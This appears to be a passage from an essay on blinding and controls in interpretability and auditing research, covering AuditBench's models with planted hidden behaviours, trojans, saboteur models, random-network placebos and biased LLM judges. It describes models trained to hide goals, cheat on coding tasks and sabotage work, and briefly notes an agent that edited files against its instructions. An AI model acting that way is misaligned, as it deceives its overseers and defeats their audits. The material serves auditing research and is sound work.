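| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by another automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the investigator gives the model the beginning of a document, outside any chat, and the model continues it. Text completion made no difference when the investigator had to write the beginnings itself, but it helped a great deal when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied beginnings at once and the investigator received all the results.

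Five of the tools read or modify activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict if its calculation stopped at an earlier layer. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the weaker training against disclosure, the five tools together raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but the rate on models trained on conversations was about 34% with or without them. On models with the stronger training, the investigator's success rate was 3 to 4 points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

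Some individual results were more impressive. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to particular laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. With the sparse autoencoder it found the behaviour in 8 runs, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either of two prompting tools.

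One model praises people from Anthropic. The tool that helped the investigator discover this prompts the model to write the next message from a user. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator tested how it treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. No tool that used activations helped.

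The 896 runs per set-up make the averages look more precise than they are, because the runs cover only 14 behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. A different choice of 14 behaviours could easily have given a much higher or lower average.

### Why good tools did not help the agent

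Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They told a judge the planted behaviour, showed it each piece of a tool's output, and asked whether the output would help an investigator who didn't know the behaviour. In another test, a model that didn't know the behaviour made ten guesses at it from the output alone. Some tools did well in these tests but did not improve the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

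The agent sometimes did not use the tool it was offered. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Tools could also distract the agent. With summaries from Petri, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas from the summaries. It became better at spotting the model that agrees with users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs instead of 17) but worse at spotting the concern for animal welfare (37 instead of 60). Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

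In other cases the agent saw the evidence and did not understand it. In the model that cheats on programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating. Those features are an obvious clue to somebody who knows the answer. Researchers who plant a behaviour and then look for it with their own tool are like unblinded assessors, and they may credit the tool with a discovery that depended on what they already knew.

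The gap may exist partly because the investigator was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it could narrow as agents improve. They also think they could have got more out of the tools with further work.

### How AuditBench differs from a blind injection

LIGO's injection exercise in 2010 had the same basic design, but it differed from AuditBench in ways that affect what the results mean.

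| | LIGO's exercise | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the answer | A few members, with a sealed envelope | The researchers and the judge |
| What the analysts expect | Any number of fakes, including none | One planted behaviour |
| What they can examine | All data except the injection channels | The model's outputs and, with some tools, its activations |
| How many answers they may give | One finished paper | Ten predictions |
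| How they measure false alarms | Recordings shifted in time | No blanks |

The second row matters most because the AuditBench researchers tell the investigator at the start that they have inserted a specific behaviour, and they keep reminding it to continue searching. LIGO's analysts, by contrast, had to decide whether they had a signal at all. AuditBench therefore measures whether an investigator can identify a behaviour it knows is there, not whether it can tell a model with a planted behaviour from an ordinary one.

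The benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 of its models have one. Sheshadri and colleagues used the unmodified Llama to check how strongly the modified models showed their planted behaviours, but the reported success rates all come from the modified models.

Allowing ten predictions makes false alarms harder to see, because an agent that makes one correct prediction and nine wrong ones scores as well as one that makes only the correct prediction. It also makes lucky matches more likely. If each of ten independent guesses had a 4.3% chance of matching by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.957^10, or about 36%, the score for chat alone. The true chance is probably much lower, because the behaviours are specific and the judge was told to reject vague descriptions. Luck should affect every tool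 about equally, so it does not explain the difference between 35.5% and 58.0%.

The researchers could easily measure how often guesses are right by chance by comparing the guesses about one model with the description of a behaviour planted in another. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in a similar study, *The Model Organism Lottery*, and found that activation oracles produced very few accidental matches.

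Some guesses scored as wrong may describe real behaviours. Llama may have had odd behaviours before any were planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. An investigator who reports one of these receives no credit.

Another difference is that the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours. They used these models to choose, for instance, how strongly to steer and which features to discard as noise, and the reported averages include them. These models were 21% of the total but covered 43% of the behaviours, and Klein and Roodman's limit for keeping such data is about 30%. The tuning probably raised the tools' scores, and the sparse autoencoder's success with the model that is sceptical of AI regulation involved one of the six behaviours. Higher scores do not weaken the finding that tools using activations did poorly, though. Sheshadri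 and colleagues give results for every model, so readers can work out the averages for the other eight behaviours.

Like LIGO's injection team, the researchers planted something by accident, because about 11% of the examples in one method of training against disclosure taught the model to write the user's message instead of its own. An automated scan of 11,060 investigations found models doing this in 20% of them. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. Without the scan, an investigator might have recognised these models by this error.

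### Audits that included blanks

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, ran a blank test on AuditBench's base model, an unmodified Llama. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of answers from a model and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. When the answers came from the unmodified Llama, Claude correctly concluded "none" in 8%, 49% or 53% of attempts, depending on Llama's instructions. The rate was 8% when the instructions forbade Llama to deny having a goal.

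The false-alarm rate was therefore between 47% and 92%, far too high for a search in which few models have a hidden behaviour. These figures do not apply directly to AuditBench, because this auditor only read answers to fixed questions and could not investigate further. The figures also come from repeated samples of a single blank, like the entries for the empty box in the LHC Olympics.

Most of the false reports described a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which a careful reader could discount because it might be said of almost any chatbot. But that goal resembles one of the 14 planted behaviours, a secret wish to make users emotionally attached. On models with that behaviour, an investigator might be credited with a success for a guess it would have made about any model.

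In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models as controls. An automated agent tested all five in thousands of conversations. Sam Bowman, who reviews Anthropic's models before release, then had two hours to work out which were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and gave each benign model a less than 50% chance of being one.

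Someone guessing would get all five right one time in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs, and one time in 32 if they did not, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because by the calculation for physics blanks, two benign models with no false alarm are compatible with a true rate as high as 78%.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it averaged its scores and wrote its summary. The two benign models made the saboteurs harder to identify because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If Treutlein and colleagues had used a released model as the comparison, the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. But that comparison would have been unfair, because the saboteurs started from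 one of the two benign models and shared its general faults.

### Networks whose algorithm is known

In an auditing game, the person who holds the answer key knows what the model does but not how. Training on 3,000 conversations produces a model that flatters users, but it does not reveal which components produce the flattery. To test a claim about a circuit, the key holder needs a network whose internal algorithm is known.

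One way to get a network whose mechanism is known is to write the algorithm and convert it into weights. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models). Suppose a program counts how often the current word has already appeared. An attention head can attend equally to each earlier copy of the word and to a marker at the start of the text. If there are three earlier copies, the marker receives a quarter of the attention, and the next layer converts 1/4 into a count of 3. Whoever compiled the program knows which head does the matching and which layer does the conversion.

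Compiled networks look artificial, and *InterpBench*, a collection of test networks, was built to address this drawback. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the *InterpBench* developers train a new network to match the compiled one part by part, and penalise any contribution from components that should not be involved. The training uses the same kind of swap as activation patching. If copying one component's activations from another input changes the compiled network's answer, the same swap in the new network should change its answer in the same way. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of ordinary networks, but the circuit is still known.

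In these networks, the components outside the circuit serve as blanks. Suppose that 5 of a network's 30 components belong to the circuit, and an analyst names 6 components, 4 of them correctly. She has found 80% of the circuit and raised false alarms on 2 of the 25 other components. AuditBench can't provide this false-alarm rate.

However, the algorithms are small, and converting them into networks sometimes fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs. One took too long to compile, and 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. The 8 that were added may well be the easiest programs to build into a network, and perhaps also the easiest to find there.

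*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* adds a description of what each component does, written by hand and checked against the original program. Analysts can therefore be graded on explaining a component as well as locating it. The test also addresses part of the identifiability problem, because it has one correct answer by construction. However, the circuits in an ordinary model such as GPT-2 small may still have more than one correct description.

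Trojans, also called backdoors, fall between planted behaviours and compiled programs. A trojan is a hidden rule that produces a particular response to a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier might label any photograph containing a small yellow sticker as a bus. The key holder knows the exact trigger and response, so can easily check whether an analyst has recovered them, but training still determines which components carry out the rule.

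An analyst who doesn't know the trigger will rarely see the response. AuditBench's model that praises people from Anthropic is a mild example, and no tool that uses activations helped to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2024 work in which probes detected when a model with a trojan was about to misbehave. That is easier than finding the trigger beforehand. Szablewski and colleagues tested the harder task. Each of their planted behaviours has a trigger and a response, and they ran activation oracles on prompts without the trigger. The results varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model.

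### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Salting works only if analysts can't recognise the fake events. Planted behaviours may be recognisable, because training on thousands of similar examples can leave marks that a naturally acquired behaviour would not.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 models with planted behaviours. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens. They then translated this average into words, or added it to the activations while the model wrote. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. With the average difference added, its response to a request for a joke about a barista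 and a physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 was given these results and allowed up to five exchanges with the models. It identified at least the general topic of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat, with up to 50 exchanges, did so for 39%. The GPT-5 agent gave a largely correct description for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

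Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Because every training example concerns the same subject, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards that subject, even when the text is about something else. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models predicted their training texts less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

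AuditBench shows how such traces can distort a comparison of tools. The most successful tool, text completion with a helper, found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. A tool that prompts a model to continue documents is good at revealing that the model was trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour, but a model that had developed the behaviour by itself would not have been trained on such documents.

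Szablewski and colleagues studied the effect of training more systematically by planting three harmless behaviours in two small models, using seven training methods. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whichever method had planted it, since a stronger behaviour is easier to find. The methods included imitation of example conversations, training on documents, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic method, they rebuilt one stage of a model's original preference training and altered some of its data, so the model acquired the behaviour along with everything else it learned at that stage.

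How easily the tools found a behaviour still varied greatly with the method used to plant it. The realistic version was usually among the hardest to detect. The researchers also made 95 usable models by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a model with a planted behaviour. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the distilled ones. The submarine behaviour was harder to find when the researchers trained it on synthetic text instead of existing text, although it appeared just as often. The order of the training data made little difference, so the variation is not just noise between training runs.

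The models here have about a billion parameters, and their planted behaviours are harmless. A larger model might represent a sophisticated behaviour, such as deception, more clearly or less clearly than a small model represents submarines.

### Replies to the realism objection

The evidence is mostly against the view that a benchmark of planted behaviours can rank tools correctly without being realistic. In Szablewski and colleagues' study, the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. In AuditBench, the tools that use activations went from helping to hurting when the researchers changed the training. If a ranking depends on how the benchmark was built, it is weak evidence of how the tools would rank on a model with no planted behaviours.

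A more practical reply is to plant behaviours in ways that leave fewer traces. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. In their tests, even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones reduced the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. Szablewski and colleagues, who used equal amounts, got less consistent results. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

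Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers should check that the planted behaviour took hold, that the model kept its general abilities, and that its written reasoning and activations still look natural. In tests on models with planted demographic biases in medical reasoning, preference training kept the model closer to the original than imitation training did. Wang and colleagues also propose a method based on merging models, which preserved abilities and naturalness better.

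Checks like these can rule out a bad plant, but they can't show that a planted behaviour resembles a natural one. Making a plant harder to find doesn't make it more realistic either. Distilled models are a harder test, but nobody knows whether a hidden goal that arose during ordinary training would be as hard to read as a distilled behaviour, harder, or as easy as one learned from 40,000 documents. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on models that were made in many ways but show the behaviour equally strongly, and not relying on the result for any single model. Sheshadri and colleagues give similar advice.

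The other way to check realism is to test the same tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues did this with CHIVE and found no gain. They consider it unclear whether success on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

Failures on planted behaviours are easier to interpret than successes. If a tool can't find a strong behaviour that has left obvious traces, its users need a good reason to trust it with a weak one that has not. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models in AuditBench, and Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results because they gave so little usable signal. The tool-to-agent gap still complicates such failures, because an agent may not have used what the tool showed it. Before blaming the tool, a researcher should check whether a blinded person could have found the answer from the same output.

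## Blinded raters and untrained control networks

Whether a feature makes sense is partly a matter of opinion, and the raters have often built the tool that found it. Interpretability researchers can borrow several methods that clinical trials use to guard against this kind of bias. They can hide from raters which tool produced a feature, select features at random before anyone has seen them, and run the same tool on an untrained network as a placebo.

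### Rating features without knowing their source

Besides its blind case studies, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* contains a blinded comparison of transcoders and SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, and found the texts that activate each feature most strongly. They then shuffled the 100 features and judged each one from its texts without knowing which tool it came from. They looked up the sources only after judging every feature.

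They rated 41 transcoder features as interpretable, 8 as possibly interpretable and 1 as uninterpretable. For the SAE, the numbers were 38, 8 and 4. The transcoder therefore did better by 6 percentage points (82% against 76%). The standard error of this difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.76 × 0.24/50) ≈ 0.081,

or about 8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +22 points. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feature are about equally interpretable, which is fair. They also write that transcoders carry no penalty compared with SAEs, which is more than the data can show, because a penalty of 10 points would fit them too. Narrowing the interval to 6 points either way would take about 350 features of each kind.

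A better design makes small samples more informative. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested a new kind of SAE that computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE or layer each came from. Each rater wrote an explanation of each feature, if there was one, and chose "yes", "maybe" or "no" for whether the feature was interpretable.

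The researchers arranged the features in 171 pairs. Both features in a pair came from the same part of the same model and went to the same rater, so a strict rater lowered both scores equally. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the new SAE averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test for an advantage of the new SAE gave a p-value of 0.06. Rajamanoharan and colleagues claim only that its features are at least comparable.

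They also disclose that, because of a software problem, raters judged some features in a separate batch and so knew which part of the network these came from. The raters still didn't know which kind of SAE had produced the features, so this probably did not affect the comparison. CONSORT asks trial authors to report this kind of detail, which the word "blinded" alone does not convey.

In a follow-up, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, again in random order. The SAEs were of three kinds, including another new one. The raters saw examples from the whole range of each feature's activity and rated all three kinds about equally interpretable. So in three blinded comparisons, no new kind of SAE clearly beat the old one on interpretability. Either the kinds are similarly interpretable, or asking people whether a feature makes sense is not sensitive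 enough to tell them apart.

Some recent studies instead give raters a question with a right answer. *SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a method for writing descriptions of features. Three annotators each worked through 50 features, reading a description and two texts with similar meanings, then trying to pick the text that activates the feature. The researchers hid the names of the methods, the feature numbers and the correct answers. The annotators averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50 with the new method's descriptions, and fewer with those from older methods. Guessing would average 25. An annotator's preferences have little effect on the score because the network's activations determine the correct answer.

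*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also relied on opinions, but used more raters to compare three ways of generating images that show what a feature of a vision model responds to. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images for each of 100 randomly chosen features, without seeing the methods' names. The paper's own method scored highest with the human raters and both AI models.

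*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used only AI raters. It tested SAEs that store far fewer numbers than usual, using 25 features each from an ordinary SAE and two compressed ones. Two AI models rated every feature three times, with each feature identified only by an anonymous number. They could name a concept for all 25 features from the ordinary SAE, 24 from the moderately compressed one and 21 from the most compressed one. The paper describes moderate compression as statistically indistinguishable from none. But with only 25 features, even the ordinary SAE's result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. If the ordinary and most compressed SAEs were equally good, all four failures would still fall in the same SAE about one time in nine by chance.

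### Drawing features before anyone has seen them

Blinded raters can't correct for a biased choice of features. In a trial, allocation concealment stops a doctor from delaying a frail patient's enrollment until the next assignment is the one the doctor wants. The equivalent in interpretability is to draw features at random from the full list, before anyone knows how they behave, and to keep every feature drawn.

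It is difficult to keep every feature in the sample. Suppose that 40% of an SAE's features are interpretable, and a researcher draws 50 and finds that 20 make sense. She discards 15 of the other 30 because they are active on scraps of punctuation or computer code and look like faults in her data. She then draws 15 replacements, of which about 6 will make sense, so she now has about 26 interpretable features out of 50. Her estimate has risen from 40% to 52%, though she may believe she was only cleaning her data.

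Features can also be selected before the random draw. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scored 100 features from each SAE, drawn uniformly at random from a pool of "interpretable features" that had passed filters on how strongly and in how many contexts they were active. Suppose two SAEs have 10,000 features each, and 9,000 of the first SAE's features pass the filters but only 3,000 of the second's do. If 80% of the features in each pool are meaningful, both SAEs score 80%, although the first pool has 7,200 meaningful features and the second has 2,400.

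Filters are often reasonable, since nobody can interpret a feature that is never active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left out features that were active on fewer than one token in a million. It also reported that this removed 1% or less of the features in the SAEs it lists, so readers can see that the filter hardly mattered.

Choosing prompts requires the same care. In the study of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher might drop prompts on which the model gives the wrong name, since there is no correct behaviour to explain. This rule is sensible if she writes it down first and applies it to every prompt. If she applies it only after noticing where her circuit fails, she is like a trial investigator who excludes patients after learning their outcomes.

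Nobody seems to have surveyed how often interpretability papers select features or prompts at random. Random draws are common in papers that compare SAEs, but studies of a single circuit more often start from a behaviour the researcher picked. Even a random draw is hard to check afterwards, because a researcher could repeat it until she liked the result. A colleague could prevent this by choosing the random seed, and anyone could then reproduce the list and see whether a feature had been replaced.

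### Random networks as a placebo

The placebo group in a drug trial shows how much patients improve without the drug. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what an SAE finds in an untrained network. They copied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size, and trained SAEs on the activations of both the originals and the copies.

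The language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. It then used each description in a variant of the detection test, where it saw texts with some tokens marked and judged in which texts the marks fitted the description. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the random networks overlapped.

A further control shows that the judge did not simply approve everything. The researchers kept the trained weights but gave every token a new list of random numbers each time it appeared, so the network never received the same input twice for the same word. The scores fell to about chance.

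This control also suggests that random networks do so well because they scramble the same word in a similar way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "river", which makes the feature very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In trained networks, features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represent more abstract things. In random networks, features respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

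Trained and untrained networks differ, but the usual score does not measure the difference. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. A trial that tested a painkiller by recording patients' temperatures would have the same problem.

Earlier studies had found a clearer gap between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that the scores separated the two in single-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues saw some of the same gap in their smallest models, where random networks scored lower. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language is a special case because a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

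### Turning the placebo into a test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which found apparent signs of film-review sentiment in a random BERT, also proposes a remedy. Researchers run their method on the trained network and on many random copies, and count how many copies score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

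The paper applied this test to probes, using 20 random networks each time. The first probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's average activations on each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on the trained network did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. The averages from a random network probably still contain information about which words are in a review, and a word like "awful" is good evidence that the review is negative.

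Many findings failed this placebo test, but some concepts held up better. Probes for parts of speech beat the random-network probes only in BERT's middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name clearly beat the random-network probes by the final layers.

The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the test can hardly reach significance with so few controls. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. If even one random network matches or beats the trained one by chance, the p-value rises to at least 9.5% and the result counts as a failure. Correcting for tests on BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass. The paper reports that the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so training may well have contributed something that 20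 controls could not confirm.

The researchers themselves call beating random networks a very low bar, because it leaves the identifiability problem unsolved.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. They left the language model, Gemma-2-2B, unchanged and built SAEs with random parts that training could not change, or could change only a little. If an SAE's scores come from the features it learns, these limits should lower them. The "soft-frozen" version, in which every feature had to stay close to a random starting direction, scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. It also did about as well as the fully trained SAE in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without making Parisians speak Japanese.

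However, "close" was defined loosely, as a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction that meets this rule can still have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a concept that was at right angles to it at the start. That is a large shift in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore more like a reduced dose than a placebo, because training can still move its directions substantially toward new concepts.

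The versions with fully random parts did worse. When Korznikov and colleagues randomly fixed what each feature responds to, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. When they randomly fixed the directions that rebuild the activations, the SAE reproduced 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%. But this SAE could still match the trained one when they looked for the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a text's language. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, so this score is weak evidence of what an SAE has learned.

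Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data, building every activation from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four kinds of SAE found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The SAEs still reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. They present all these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

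*SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAE features to check predictions about clinical trials. A language model named each feature, and the researchers scored the features on passages written to fit the names. Random directions and single units seemed to do about as well as SAE features. The researchers then scored each feature on passages written for a different feature's name, where scores should be low. SAE features scored only 2% to 4%, but random directions and single units still scored 36% to 66% because they are active on almost any text, which makes their scores on the matching passages suspect.

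### Raters who recognise the method

Hiding a method's name is not enough to blind raters if they can recognise its features. In the transcoder comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues noted that 16 of the SAE's interpretable features seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's. A rater using only this clue would guess "SAE" for these 22 features and "transcoder" for the other 78. She would be right 16 times in the first group and 44 times in the second, or 60 times out of 100, which is only slightly better than chance. Raters who compare images may find it easier to identify the method, since different ways of generating images often produce visibly different styles.

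Researchers can check for functional unblinding as trial investigators do, by asking raters after each judgement which method they think produced the feature. Raters who have never worked with the methods are less likely to recognize the method, although they may also be worse at interpreting features.

This problem would be harder in a blinded comparison of trained and random networks. Raters who saw many single-token features from a late layer could reasonably suspect that the network was random. But those features are also the reason to consider the random network less interesting, so the clue that unblinds the raters is part of what they should be judging. The same thing happens in a drug trial when patients guess their treatment correctly because the drug worked.

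### Language models as outcome assessors

People can't rate tens of thousands of features, so language models do most of the rating, and researchers usually check the models' ratings against human ones. *C2R* (2026) reports that its judge, GPT-5-mini, matched human verdicts 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated whether interpretations of 40 features were plausible, without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. They agreed on 37 of the 40, and the automated scores agreed with one researcher on 38 and with the other on 37.

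Such figures are reassuring about random mistakes but not about bias, as with the two assessors in the invented wound trial. The task may also be a poor measure. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9, although the features did not respond to any of the new texts written to activate them. For three of them, the fault may lie in how the new texts began. The paper also shows features with scores of 0.6 or less that make sense when a person looks at them.

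There is good evidence that a visible source label can sway a language model's judgement. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) asked models to choose between two outputs, one labelled as coming from a language model and the other from traditional machine learning. With the labels visible, the standard judge never declared a tie and heavily favoured the language model. When both outputs came from a language model and one was falsely labelled, the labels alone changed the judge's verdicts. A different judging procedure removed nearly all of the effect, but the judge using it often declined to choose.

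LLM judges also favour work identified as their own. In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o compared its own answers with those of smaller models. It showed little bias when it did not know which answers were its own, but when it did know, the win rate shifted by 13 points in its favour. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. Blinded models showed no preference for their own selections. With labels, they raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered those marked as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

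Judges' explanations do not reliably reveal whether a text's source influenced their verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that information about the source often changed verdicts without the judges mentioning it in their explanations.

Removing the names does not always help, however. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to the same 200 medical questions with and without the names of the models that wrote them. All eight preferred their own answers even when the names were hidden. Showing the names mostly made little difference, and the only change that remained statistically significant was in Claude Opus, whose preference for its own answers weakened. The models may recognise their own style, or they may write the kind of answer they consider good. Chae and colleagues had removed style from the comparison, which probably explains why their result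 differed.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that revealing the author had a negligible effect on scores for factual questions but a significant effect for politically sensitive ones. It proposes that judges commit their scores to a public record before anyone discloses the names, so that outsiders can verify that the evaluation was blind.

These results suggest that language models are safer judges of whether a description predicts a feature's activity, a question with a right answer, than of how coherent or interesting a feature seems. They also raise a doubt about using the same model to write descriptions and apply them, as Heap and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 70B and Korznikov and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. A model may predict activity from its own descriptions better than a person or another model would, which could raise every score, including the placebo's.

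No study seems to have tested directly whether judges of neural-network features favour a method when they can see its name. This would be easy to test. Researchers could take 200 features from two tools and have a language model rate each one twice, once with the tool's name and once without, and then swap the names on half of them. The Canadian multiple sclerosis trial needed two neurologists for every patient because a doctor can't forget what he knows. A language model keeps no memory between ratings, so the same model could give both the blinded and the unblinded ratings.

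## When the analyst is an AI system that may already know the answer

A language model that rates features doesn't remember its earlier ratings, but it retains much of what it read in training, which may include papers about the network it is studying. That knowledge matters more when an AI agent carries out the whole analysis.

In one respect, AI agents are easier to blind than people, because software can control what they see, as it did for CHIVE's predictor agents. Instructions alone are not enough. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability studies. In early tests, it sometimes edited the files it was checking, against its instructions. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a study with no technical barrier, and cautions readers not to treat it as formally blinded.

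No barrier of this kind can remove what a model learned in training. Physicists can tolerate this because knowing the accepted value of a quantity doesn't tell them what their own data will give. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carry out whole analyses of archived collider data. The agents could read published papers, and a person controlled the one step at which the result was unblinded. But an agent that re-analyses a published circuit is studying the same network as the paper, so if it remembers the paper, it already knows the answer.

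### Six published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce the findings of human experts. They chose six published analyses that each list the components of a circuit and describe what each group of components does. Two cover how GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M handle sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification. The others cover acronyms, years, the colours of objects, and which object is in which box.

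The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could see where an attention head attended, use the logit lens and patch activations, including on prompts it wrote itself. After each round it proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. It then described what the component does, and Claude sorted the components into groups. GPT-5 matched each description to a published one.

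The agent often agreed with the published accounts, but Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one go. So either the agent's own experiments added little or the scores did not depend much on experiments.

### A circuit recited from memory

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, without letting it run experiments or search the web. The answer they reproduce identifies 16 of the circuit's 18 heads by layer and head number and gives their published roles. It also includes one head that isn't in their list and gives one listed head a second, wrong role. GPT-5 recalled the circuit less accurately, with six heads in the right roles and two in the wrong ones. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it could have read the published account into a vague description.

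This was easy to miss because the agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. Its answers were also imperfect, which could suggest that it was not relying on memory, but the model could recite nearly the whole circuit.

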